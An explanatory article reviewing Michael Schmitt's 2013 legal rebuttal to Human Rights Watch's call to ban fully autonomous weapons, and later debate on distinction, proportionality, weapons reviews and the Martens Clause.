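# Michael Schmitt's 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch on banning autonomous weapons

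## What did Human Rights Watch argue in 2012, and what was Schmitt answering?

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Navies and armies have used defensive systems like this against incoming missiles for many years. Public debate over whether states should ban the more independent versions began in November 2012, and an exchange that winter between Human Rights Watch and Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer, set out many of the legal arguments.

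On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The 50-page report called for a treaty against "fully autonomous weapons", which did not yet exist. On 5 February 2013, the *Harvard National Security Journal* published Michael N. Schmitt's rebuttal, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*.

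Schmitt chaired the International Law Department at the United States Naval War College and held an honorary chair at Durham University in Britain. According to a note on his first page, he wrote for himself and not for the Defense Department. The disclaimer matters because he takes his definition of an autonomous weapon from the department and often cites its policies. He had also debated Human Rights Watch before. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq he published a legal assessment of how the parties had fought, and Dinah Pokempner, Marc Garlasco and Bonnie Docherty answered him in the same yearbook with *Off target on the Iraq campaign* (2003). They opened by remarking that the field had until recently been the "redoubt of military lawyers and the International Committee of the Red Cross". Schmitt mentions the episode with good humour and says that he and the organisation usually agree on the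 main issues.

The law professor Kenneth Anderson and his co-author Matthew Waxman also criticized the report, attacking its policy and its confident predictions about technology. On the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Anderson noted that Schmitt had already posted his reply on SSRN, an online archive of working papers, and explained that Schmitt, unlike the other critics, argued from within legal doctrine.

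### The law that both sides invoke

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight it. Some of it is in treaties, and the most important one for this dispute is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The rest is customary law, which binds all states because they follow it in practice and accept it as law. The United States never joined the Protocol but accepts many of its rules as custom, so Schmitt specifies which rules are customary.

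Three duties govern attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a proper target, if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker must also take precautions by doing what is feasible to verify the target, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and choosing the weapons and tactics that put civilians at least risk. Schmitt thought this last duty central to the controversy and found it "somewhat inexplicable" that the report had not examined it.

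The fourth idea is that IHL treats a forbidden weapon differently from a forbidden use of a permitted weapon. A rifle is lawful, Schmitt writes on page 3, though a soldier who shoots a civilian with it breaks the law. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, even against enemy troops. Banning a weapon removes it from the arsenal, whereas misusing a rifle is a reason to prosecute the soldier, and the rifle remains lawful. Schmitt's main complaint about *Losing Humanity* is that it blurs this distinction.

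### The case in *Losing Humanity*

The report first addresses distinction, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would lack the "ability to sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians". This would matter most in current conflicts, where fighters often wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct. A soldier can sometimes read another person's intentions, but Human Rights Watch did not believe a machine could. It also expected enemies to fool the machines by hiding weapons or exploiting the limits of their sensors.

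Human Rights Watch argued that the proportionality test "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment behind it. It reached the same conclusion about military necessity, the principle that confines force to what a lawful military purpose requires. Schmitt replies that this principle underlies the whole body of law and is not a separate rule that a weapon could break. Human Rights Watch claimed only that fully autonomous weapons "might contravene" the Martens Clause, a treaty provision dating from 1899 that protects people under "principles of humanity" and "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers the case.

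Human Rights Watch also made arguments that were not legal. It argued that compassion sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, that robots have none, and that a dictator could turn such machines on the population without fearing that troops would refuse. It conceded that replacing soldiers with machines could save military lives, but warned that this could also make going to war easier and so shift the burden of war onto civilians. These claims about politics and psychology would keep some force even if engineers solved every problem of target recognition, and a purely legal rebuttal does not answer them. Schmitt does respond to the point about compassion, noting that emotion has also driven atrocities, including those in Rwanda and Darfur.

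The report's last argument concerns responsibility. If a fully autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully, a court might look to the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer, but the report found no "fair and effective way" to hold any of them to account. Without the prospect of punishment, the law would deter less, and victims would see nobody punished.

Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore recommended a treaty that would absolutely prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, along with national laws and policies to the same end. They also wanted governments to review technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, starting at the beginning of development. Anderson objected that the report did not make clear whether these reviews would cover robotics outside the weapons field. Human Rights Watch later specified that a ban on developing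 the weapons would not ban the development of all fully autonomous robotics.

The Human Rights Watch report is inconsistent about how certain its legal finding is. On page 30, in a passage that Schmitt quotes, it calls the finding an "initial evaluation" and says the robots "would appear to be incapable" of following key principles. The next sentence says without qualification that the machines "would be unable" to follow the rules, and the report's opening summary and the press release are equally unqualified. This matters because a provisional judgment about weapons that do not exist is a reason for caution, and perhaps for a precautionary treaty, but it cannot show that every possible weapon of the class would break the law.

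Schmitt quotes both versions and argues against the unqualified one. He adds on page 2 that if these weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law would already forbid them, whether or not states signed a treaty. That weakens the report's legal finding as an argument for new law. The treaty would not be redundant, though, because it would also ban development and production, and states could agree to it without first settling who is right about the existing rules.

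### In, on and out of the loop

The two sides defined their subject differently. *Losing Humanity* sorts weapons by where a human stands in the "loop", the sequence of decisions that ends in an attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

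| Who selects the target | *Losing Humanity* | Directive 3000.09 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous | Armed drones, "fire and forget" missiles |
| The weapon, while a human watches and can stop it | Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Aegis, Patriot, Iron Dome |
| The weapon, with no human input | Human out of the loop | Autonomous (a term that also covers the supervised systems) | No lethal system in US service in 2013 |

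With a "fire and forget" missile, the pilot picks the target, the missile locks onto it, and nobody steers it after that. Some versions lock on only after launch. The Department still counts those versions as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only targets a human has chosen. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the missile.

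Aegis protects ships and Patriot protects ground forces from missiles that arrive with little warning. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets. It can run automatically on preset parameters, but its operators can step in. Schmitt puts all three in the supervised category, so by the Department's definition, autonomous weapon systems were already in service when he wrote.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a briefing paper from April 2013, leaves "automatic" defences such as Iron Dome and the American Phalanx ship-defence gun outside the ban proposed in the 2012 report. The organisation reasoned that these defences carry out a programmed sequence in a structured setting, while a fully autonomous weapon would move more freely in a less predictable one. The term "fully autonomous weapon" also covers weapons with a human on the loop if the supervision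 is too limited to count.

That second step is sensible, since an operator with half a second to object has very little control, but it leaves unclear which weapons the ban would cover. The same briefing paper asks whether one operator overseeing a dozen weapons would meet the Pentagon's standard of human judgment, and acknowledges that such a standard is hard to define at this stage. The question is just as hard to answer for the organisation's own category.

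Schmitt's use of "autonomous" is also confusing. On page 3 he objects to a ban on "autonomous weapon systems altogether" and says that no such weapons have left the drawing board. On page 4 he adopts a definition that includes Patriot, which was already in use. These passages are consistent only if the first refers to weapons with no human on the loop, which is how he uses "fully autonomous" elsewhere. He attributes the phrase "fully autonomous" to the Defense Department, but the Directive's glossary has no such category. Even in this narrow sense, his page 3 claim has a partial exception, which he records in a footnote. The United States already had an air-launched decoy that flies a programmed route and jams enemy radar, a use of autonomy without lethal force.

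Schmitt also had a different weapon in mind from the one in the report. He wrote that no country was contemplating a weapon that would hunt and kill without limits on the area or the type of target, and that a human would always have to program those limits. Much of the later disagreement depends on whether one imagines a robot patrolling a city street or a system that someone has confined to empty desert.

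### What the Pentagon had decided

Schmitt's footnote dates the Directive to 2 November 2012, but the document is dated 21 November, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, so the report could not have taken it into account. Schmitt used the Directive as evidence that states were already alert to the humanitarian problem.

The Directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It allows semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal force. Supervised autonomous weapons may defend bases and crewed vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks, but may not select human beings as targets. Other autonomous weapons may apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, and only against equipment.

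The policy allows weapons outside these limits if two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve them, once before formal development and again before fielding. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive most of the conditions for that approval, but never the legal review. Human Rights Watch welcomed the policy as effectively a moratorium but criticised its exceptions. It also noted that the policy did not bind the CIA and would lapse within ten years unless the Department renewed it.

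The Directive calls for "appropriate" human judgment without specifying how much, but people often take it to require a human in the loop. An army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said publicly in 2021 that it did, and an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, calls the colonel "simply wrong". Human Rights Watch had made a similar mistake in 2013, when it credited the policy with a "basic requirement" of that kind. The Department of Defense replaced the Directive on 25 January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the new version keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon system almost word for word.

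### Schmitt's answer

Schmitt makes three claims against the report. First, he denies that autonomous weapon systems are unlawful as a class. He accepts that someone could build one that is unlawful in itself, and says lawyers must judge each system separately.

His second claim is that existing law is strong enough to protect civilians. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to these weapons as they do to any other, "from a rock to a rocket". This is a stronger claim about the law than the first, because a weapon can pass the test for lawful weapons and armies can still regularly misuse it. Schmitt himself remarks that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare".

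Schmitt's third claim is that a ban is premature. Nobody yet knew what the weapons would look like, and if some of them turned out to harm fewer civilians than the alternatives, banning them would lead to more deaths. Schmitt admits on page 37 that nobody could yet show that this would happen, but he says nobody could rule it out either. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division at Human Rights Watch, thought the weapons should be banned before they existed, because the more countries invested in the technology, the harder it would be to persuade them to give it up.

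## Are autonomous weapons unlawful in themselves?

A weapon can be unlawful in itself either because states have banned it by name, as they did biological weapons, or because it fails one of the general tests that apply to every weapon. No treaty banned autonomous weapons by name in 2013, so Schmitt applied the general tests. He counts three, all of which appear in Additional Protocol I, and he treats them all as customary law.

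### Suffering and uncontrollable effects

Article 35(2) forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose. The rule dates from 1899 and protects combatants, since attacking civilians is illegal anyway. Autonomy has almost no bearing on this rule because it concerns the injury, and a bullet does the same damage whether a soldier or a computer chose the target. Schmitt does imagine an autonomous system that would break the rule by carrying bombs whose fragments doctors would struggle to find in a wounded soldier, but those bombs would also make a piloted aircraft unlawful.

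Article 51(4)(c) covers weapons that may strike accurately but have effects nobody can control. The standard example is a contagious disease released among enemy troops. Schmitt adds an autonomous program that searches for computer networks shared by soldiers and civilians, then attacks them with malware likely to spread through civilian systems and do physical harm. Here too, the system would be unlawful because of what it delivers.

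Autonomy matters more if nobody can control which targets the machine chooses. In 2013 Schmitt compared a malfunctioning system to a missile that loses its guidance, and he called the idea of robots "taking on a life of their own" an invention of Hollywood. Machine learning raises a more ordinary problem, because engineers train such systems on examples, and small differences between the examples and the battlefield can change how the system behaves. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, call the results "inherently unpredictable". Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*), answers that a system need only be predictable enough for a particular mission, and that less predictable systems will have fewer lawful missions. This answer is reasonable, provided commanders know how unpredictable their weapon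 is.

### Scuds, deserts and cities

Most of the legal argument concerns Article 51(4)(b), which prohibits attacks with weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Schmitt explains it with the Scud missiles that Iraq fired during the 1990–91 Gulf War. Scuds were inaccurate but not unlawful in themselves, because an army could use them lawfully against troops in open desert, and some hit very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians. Iraq broke the law by firing them towards cities, because they could not reliably hit any of the military targets there.

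Schmitt applies the same reasoning to a machine that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier. It could lawfully be used against a tank formation in a remote part of the desert, or warships far from shipping routes, because there are no civilians there for it to confuse with soldiers. Using it beside a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be illegal.

Schmitt also says an anti-personnel system designed for cities, where civilians and fighters mix, would be indiscriminate in itself, and therefore unlawful, unless its sensors and software were good enough to tell them apart. Even the desert machine needs some way of staying in the desert, such as a short range, a programmed boundary or a time limit.

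The resulting rule is that a weapon fails only if its intended use leaves no circumstance in which it can discriminate. Without the words "intended use", almost any weapon would pass, because it could be aimed at a target in an empty desert. The words also mean that the same hardware may be lawful or unlawful depending on what its makers say it is for. Schmitt writes in a footnote that many of the high-altitude bombs of the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because the standard has tightened as weapons have become more accurate. Yet an air force could have dropped those bombs on tanks in a desert, so the footnote fits his rule only if their intended use was bombing cities. If the standard does tighten with technology, a crude autonomous weapon could pass now and fail once better ones are common.

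Wood credits Schmitt with an early version of the argument and makes it more bluntly, arguing that the principle of distinction governs attacks and that weapons do not have to satisfy it by themselves. A bomb cannot tell people apart, yet it is lawful. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bomb falls where a crew aimed it, while an autonomous weapon selects among the things it encounters, so its ability to tell them apart replaces the crew's.

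Wood answers this difficulty with a hypothetical enemy command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians also work. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms well but weapons less well would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it would mistake objects such as mops and telephone receivers for rifles and pistols. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, since the commander has directed it at a military objective, and that choosing the bomb instead would be illegal. One might object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone selects and shoots them. Wood replies that only people can "attack" in the legal sense, and that machines merely "execute processes" for them.

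The example is persuasive because the building is a lawful target before the drone arrives, and everyone in it is already exposed to a lawful bombing. If the commander sends the same drone down a street instead, the only military objectives are the people it classifies as fighters. The commander has directed the drone at them only if its classification is reliable.

Few weapons would violate a rule this permissive, and Schmitt calls the likelihood that an autonomous weapon system would be unlawful in itself "very low". Civilians must then depend almost entirely on the rules about how armies use weapons for their protection. Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) objects that limiting the machines to certain locations would not stop them from spreading to forces with little regard for human life. That is a serious reason to want a treaty, but it would also apply to Scuds, and it does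 not show that existing law forbids either weapon.

### The mother and the toy guns

*Losing Humanity* illustrated its doubts about distinction with the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a fully autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

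Under Schmitt's rule, the scene with the mother and her children cannot make all autonomous weapons unlawful, because it could not occur in an empty desert. It does count against weapons meant for streets, and a machine that could not handle it would resemble Schmitt's own example of an unlawful urban system. Schmitt does not discuss the scene, but he answers the general claim behind it, that a weapon needs human insight into other people's intentions.

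Schmitt first answers that armed forces already attack without such insight. Pilots commonly fire at aircraft beyond visual range, and the US Navy's Phoenix missile could travel more than 100 nautical miles. Nobody seriously argues that these weapons are unlawful. Human Rights Watch also worried that enemies would deceive the machines, but Schmitt points out that fighters have posed as civilians for centuries to deceive human soldiers. He adds that enemies would have one more reason to do this if it made a weapon illegal.

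Schmitt then gives two examples of human error. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack the ship. The ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. Official investigators cited stress and "scenario fulfillment", which means unconsciously distorting evidence to fit an expected story. In 1994 American F-15 pilots enforcing the no-fly zone over northern Iraq flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters to identify them by sight, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Mistakes aboard the radar aircraft monitoring the area contributed.

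These cases show that a human decision does not guarantee correct identification, and that a weapon does not become unlawful because its user cannot see the target's face. They do not show whether a machine could tell a civilian from a fighter. Aircraft differ in speed, course and radio signals, but a farmer with a rifle and a guerrilla with a rifle may be indistinguishable until one of them fires. The *Vincennes* computers measured the altitude correctly, but the crew had to decide whether the aircraft was hostile. One could as easily conclude that crews need clearer displays as that machines should make the decision. Two disasters also do not establish a rate of human error that could be compared with a machine's.

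Schmitt's reply on emotion has a similar limit. He points out that emotion has driven atrocities as well as restraint. This refutes the assumption that human emotion reliably protects civilians, but it does not show that removing emotion would protect them better.

### Heller and his critics

The technical forecasts of 2012 and 2013 are now dated. Human Rights Watch said that the machines would be unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt listed sensors that could measure an object's shape, speed and material, detect sounds around it and intercept its signals, and he expected software that could recognise particular individuals. Neither had a fielded weapon of the disputed kind to examine. A newer exchange in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, which also published Schmitt's reply, draws on more evidence.

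Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who teaches international law in Copenhagen and advises the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on war crimes, began the exchange by attacking the idea that "killer robots" are unacceptable because they are not human. The journal published two replies and his response in 2025. Heller restates his test in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*: a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can show that the weapon can comply with IHL at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may outperform soldiers in the air and at sea fairly soon, but that in close fighting in dense cities this may take decades or never happen.

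This is stricter than Schmitt's rule, which requires only that a weapon have some lawful use. It also moves the argument from the legality of autonomous weapons as a class to the legality of each use.

Heller's main legal argument is that IHL mostly depends on visible facts. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. On this view, much of applying the principle of distinction is recognising objects and gestures, which people often do badly. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, counters that deciding who may be attacked takes contextual judgment, and that a classifier's output is not such a judgment. Heller asks what judgment a human uses to tell a pickup truck from a tank beyond knowing what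 each looks like. His argument is stronger on that example, but he concedes that some cases of civilians apparently joining the fighting do need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

Wood is more optimistic about wars in which fighters don't wear uniforms. A cautious program could treat everyone as a civilian until they use a weapon against soldiers or other protected people. It would fail to identify lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone, which is a military disadvantage but doesn't endanger civilians. A toy gun would still be a problem, because the program would stop treating a child who points one at a soldier as a civilian unless the machine could tell that the gun was a toy.

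The main factual question is how well machines can do this, and the published evidence is thin. Heller cited one company's figure of 94.78% accuracy in object recognition and another's of "nearly 95%" for spotting weapons, though he accepts that corporate claims need "a large grain of salt". Schwarz and Renic traced the second figure to a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They also list unsolved problems in recognising human actions, including bad weather, changing camera angles and a shortage of footage of real violence to train on. Violent and harmless movements can also look much alike.

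Even if the 95% figure were correct, we could conclude little from it without knowing where the weapon would be used. If a machine classifies both fighters and civilians correctly 95% of the time and scans a district of 2,000 people, 100 of them fighters, it will mark 95 fighters and 95 civilians as targets. Half of its targets will be civilians. At a front line with hardly any civilians, the same machine would seldom mark one. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon indiscriminate in itself, and states have not agreed on an answer. Schmitt's rule requires only that the urban system distinguish "reliably", with no numerical threshold.

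Bo adds that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, and that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller replies that soldiers also meet situations they never trained for, that psychologists have studied decisions under stress, and that armies know how accurately their soldiers shoot. The psychological research supports Heller, but the shooting figures are less useful because they measure whether soldiers hit the person they aimed at, not whether they should have aimed at them.

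Wood says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that some existing platforms recognise gestures of surrender. He bases the claim about uniforms on a 2016 policy paper and a 2020 law article. Computer vision has improved since, so he may well be right, but uniforms are the easy case. Bo reports that many states still find it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering, and civilians who have stopped fighting. Heller cites a July 2024 *New York Times* report on a quadcopter in Ukraine that locked onto a man and then followed him without a pilot, a much simpler task than working out whether he was a fighter.

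Bo also objects to comparing humans with machines, since armies mostly use the two together. Her example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets for officers to approve. According to a report in the magazine +972, one source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorises the strike, but approval this quick adds little human judgment. Heller responds that deferring to a machine does harm only when the machine is wrong. That is true, but an officer is unlikely to spot an error in 20 seconds.

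This evidence does not make autonomous weapons unlawful as a class, because a weapon that recognizes targets poorly in cities could still be lawful to use at sea. Schwarz and Renic raise a deeper objection, which better software would not remove. They argue that the laws of war were written for human agents, who understand what killing means, and that autonomous weapons therefore stand permanently outside the law. Heller answers that this argument would rule the weapons out even if they killed fewer civilians. The moral disagreement is real, but Schmitt's three tests do not require a weapon's user to understand the meaning of each death.

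### Weapons reviews

States are supposed to apply the tests before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt says that customary law obliges every state to review a new weapon before using it, though only parties to the Protocol must start during development. The United States is not a party, but its policy requires two reviews of an autonomous weapon, one before formal development and one before fielding. Any significant modification requires another review. Retraining a weapon's software on new data could qualify, so reviews might be frequent.

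The reviews are narrow. US Air Force lawyers ask whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective. They consider its normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. Schmitt says the reviews generally do not test proportionality, because nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing the details of the attack. Malware written for one target is an exception. He doubts the reviews will impede autonomous weapons as a class, and he is probably right, given how easily a weapon passes his three tests.

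### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to apply the Martens Clause as well. The clause appeals to humanity and public conscience, so an objection like that of Schwarz and Renic belongs here if it has a place in existing law. The version in Additional Protocol I applies to cases "not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements". Schmitt reads it as a safety net for gaps in the law and sees hardly any left. Treaties already restrict incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions, including any that an autonomous system might carry, and the general rules on attacks cover the rest. He considers it extremely unlikely that a future weapon would comply with all of that law and still violate the clause.

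By 2018 Human Rights Watch was arguing that the weapons would violate the clause, not just that they might. Responding to a companion article by Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, it rejected the view that there is no gap in the law, because the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons contain no specific rules on autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law covers these weapons "only in general terms" and that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen them.

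The two sides disagree about what "covered" means. If a general rule is enough to cover a case, the clause can almost never apply to a weapon, because the rule of distinction applies to all weapons. If a specific rule is needed, every new weapon is uncovered until a treaty names it. The 1987 Red Cross commentary gives Human Rights Watch some support, since it describes the clause as a safeguard against assuming that anything treaties do not expressly prohibit is allowed, however technology develops.

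The clause could apply to autonomous weapons without prohibiting them. *Heed the Call* describes three readings. The narrowest, which Britain put to the International Court of Justice in the 1990s, is that the clause merely reminds states that customary law still binds them. Human Rights Watch objects that this makes the words about humanity and conscience redundant. The broadest reading is that humanity and conscience are independent standards, and a weapon that violates either is unlawful in itself. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, using them to interpret other rules in cases of doubt. Human Rights Watch does not insist on the broadest reading, and says that the clause "at a minimum" gives states factors to consider. That is much weaker than its headline claim that the weapons would contravene the clause.

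Human Rights Watch's argument from humanity has two parts. Machines without compassion or ethical judgment would struggle to treat people humanely, and even machines that protected life adequately would fail to respect human dignity, because they could not appreciate the value of the life they took. The second part would still apply however good target recognition became, and Schmitt's 2013 article does not answer it. As evidence of the public conscience, Human Rights Watch cites opinion polls, open letters from experts and the positions of governments. By July 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban and more than 100 wanted some legally binding instrument. This support shows unease, but a government may ask for a new treaty because it thinks existing law does not prohibit the weapons.

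Human Rights Watch relies on the precedent of blinding lasers. Experts at a Red Cross meeting in 1991 invoked the Martens Clause against these weapons. The clause helped persuade states to prohibit them, but the prohibition itself came from a protocol adopted in 1995, before any army had fielded such lasers. Schmitt calls this the only contemporary case of a preemptive ban and says that states gave up very little, because lasers that blind people temporarily can generally serve the same military purpose.

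## Can the existing rules on attacks govern autonomous weapons?

The rules on attacks would have to protect civilians from most autonomous weapons. Applying them requires judgment, because they use words such as "reasonable", "excessive" and "feasible". Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be capable of such judgment, and proposed that people make the judgments beforehand and program the results into the weapon. He and a colleague, Jeffrey Thurnher, developed the idea a few months later in *Out of the Loop* (2013), published in the same journal.

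### How much doubt is too much

Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Taken literally, this would stop most attacks, because soldiers are rarely certain. Schmitt reads the rule as applying only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. That attacker may consider the danger to friendly troops, the value of the target and the likelihood of another chance to attack, so more doubt is acceptable in a firefight than in a quiet area.

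Schmitt suggests quantifying this hesitation. Software would use sensor readings to estimate the likelihood that a target is lawful. The estimate would fall if the target appeared to be a child and rise if the target held a weapon. Operators would set the level of doubt at which the system holds fire. Schmitt expects both steps to be difficult, especially setting the threshold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator allows a 2% chance that the target is a civilian in a quiet district and a 15% chance on an active battlefield. The system detects someone carrying a long object and computes a 10% chance that the person is a civilian. It would hold fire in the quiet district and shoot on the battlefield. If its estimates are accurate, ten of every hundred people it shoots at this level of doubt will be civilians. Human soldiers also take such risks, but they never have to write them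 down. A written threshold would let investigators ask who chose 15% and why, but they would have no legal figure to compare it with.

Some weapons might have a fixed threshold for doubt, and Schmitt and Thurnher say commanders must not use them where that threshold would be unreasonable. Better systems would let operators change it before launch, or remotely during the mission if they received intelligence of displaced civilians nearby. They also imagine software that automatically accepts more doubt when vehicles move towards friendly forces. That example is worrying, because families fleeing a battle may also drive towards soldiers.

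Schmitt's point about self-preservation is stronger. A soldier who waits to be sure that someone is a lawful target may die, but an army could program a machine to hold its fire until someone shoots at it. This could remove much of the doubt about whom it may attack, provided the army was willing to lose machines.

Article 52(3) contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools. Lawyers disagree about whether it is customary law and therefore binds the United States. The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare that Schmitt edited, agreed only that an attacker may strike an object whose status is in doubt "following a careful assessment". Schmitt admits that this is tautological. He would program a weapon to handle doubt about objects the same way as doubt about people.

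### How many civilians for a tank

An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker expects excessive civilian harm. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating this harm, called the collateral damage estimate. Planners use the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that civilians are inside to estimate how many civilians the attack would kill or injure. The higher the estimate, the more senior the officer who must approve the attack. The procedure does not determine whether the attack is lawful. Schmitt thought machines could usually make such estimates just as reliably, since the existing method already relies heavily on algorithms.

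Lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker reasonably expected. In Schmitt's example, an attacker expects five civilian deaths and the strike causes fifteen. The attack is lawful if five deaths would not have been excessive relative to the military advantage anticipated. This would excuse a machine's first bad estimate but not a long run of them, because a commander who knows that strikes estimated to kill five civilians keep killing fifteen can no longer reasonably expect five deaths.

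Military advantage is harder for a machine to assess than expected civilian harm, because it depends on the state of the war. Destroying a command post gains more early in a conflict than when the enemy is close to defeat, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gains more than destroying one far behind the lines. Schmitt accepted that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future.

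Schmitt's solution is for a human to set a limit in advance. The human decides that X civilian casualties would generally be acceptable for destroying a tank, and the weapon holds fire if it estimates more than X. In his February article, Schmitt wanted this limit to be both very conservative and adjustable by operators, but *Out of the Loop* requires only one or the other. Software might also adjust the limit during a mission, raising it for a concentration of tanks and changing it depending on whether a tank is heading towards or away from the front.

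| What the weapon finds | Limit on civilian deaths per tank | Deaths it expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tank heading towards the front | 1 | 1 | Attacks |
| One tank heading away from the front | 0 | 1 | Holds fire |
| One of ten tanks in a concentration | 2 | 2 | Attacks |

The limit of one civilian for a tank comes from Schmitt and Thurnher, who call it generally reasonable in intense fighting. The other figures are invented. The last row shows a problem with setting a separate limit for each target. If the weapon destroys all ten tanks, twenty civilians may die without any one strike exceeding its limit. A commander planning a single attack on the whole formation would have to decide whether twenty deaths were acceptable. Programmers who anticipated this problem could add a cap on total civilian deaths.

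Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used a harder example than a tank, in which an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, among moving civilian cars, and a school bus might appear. The aircraft would have to keep updating its estimate of the harm and also judge the military value of killing this leader at that point in the war. If its sensors recognise the bus, the estimate rises above a preset limit and the aircraft holds fire. Valuing the leader is harder, because the value of killing one commander varies far more than the value of destroying one tank. Operators could assign a value to a particular leader before launch, or they could set the limit at zero and give up some lawful attacks. The aircraft would not have to break the law, but it would be of little use against leaders nobody had considered in advance.

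Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that programmers could hardly prepare a machine for an infinite number of scenarios. It quoted a US Air Force guide that calls proportionality "an inherently subjective determination". Schmitt and Thurnher agree that it is subjective, but argue that humans still make the subjective decisions, first when they set the weapon's limits and again when a commander decides to launch. The limits serve as "shut-down criteria", much like rules of engagement, which often restrict soldiers more tightly than the law does.

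This is a good answer for limits that can only stop an attack, because an overcautious program usually does no worse than pass up a target. It is weaker for software that raises its own limit when it finds more tanks, because civilians could die if the programmers overlooked something.

Judgments made in advance also go out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher write on page 268 that the decision to use a weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer ago it was programmed. Civilians' daily movements may have changed, and jamming or deep water may stop operators from updating the limits. In 2015, Schmitt extended the point to distance in *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Might be Smarter Than Banning Them*, on the website Just Security. He wrote that the weapon will apply proportionality less reliably the longer it is out and the farther it travels, unless operators allow it to attack only when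 it estimates little or no civilian harm.

For example, operators might launch a weapon at dawn with a limit of one civilian casualty per tank destroyed, and the enemy army might collapse at noon. At two o'clock the weapon would still apply the dawn limit, although destroying a tank would now bring much less military advantage. Schmitt's concession is important because, if he is right, existing law already restricts how long and how far these weapons may roam, although no treaty sets a limit in hours or kilometres.

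Military necessity adds nothing to these rules. The law already protects people who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight, which addresses Human Rights Watch's worry about a machine that keeps attacking someone who has stopped fighting. A strike that harms civilians for no military advantage already fails the proportionality test.

### Choosing the weapon

The duty to take precautions applies before and during an attack. Schmitt says an attacker must, where feasible, use every available sensor that would improve identification. If a surveillance drone could first narrow down where the enemy forces are, the commander may not send the autonomous weapon in alone. When two targets are equally useful, the attacker must also choose the one less dangerous to civilians, such as power lines instead of substations.

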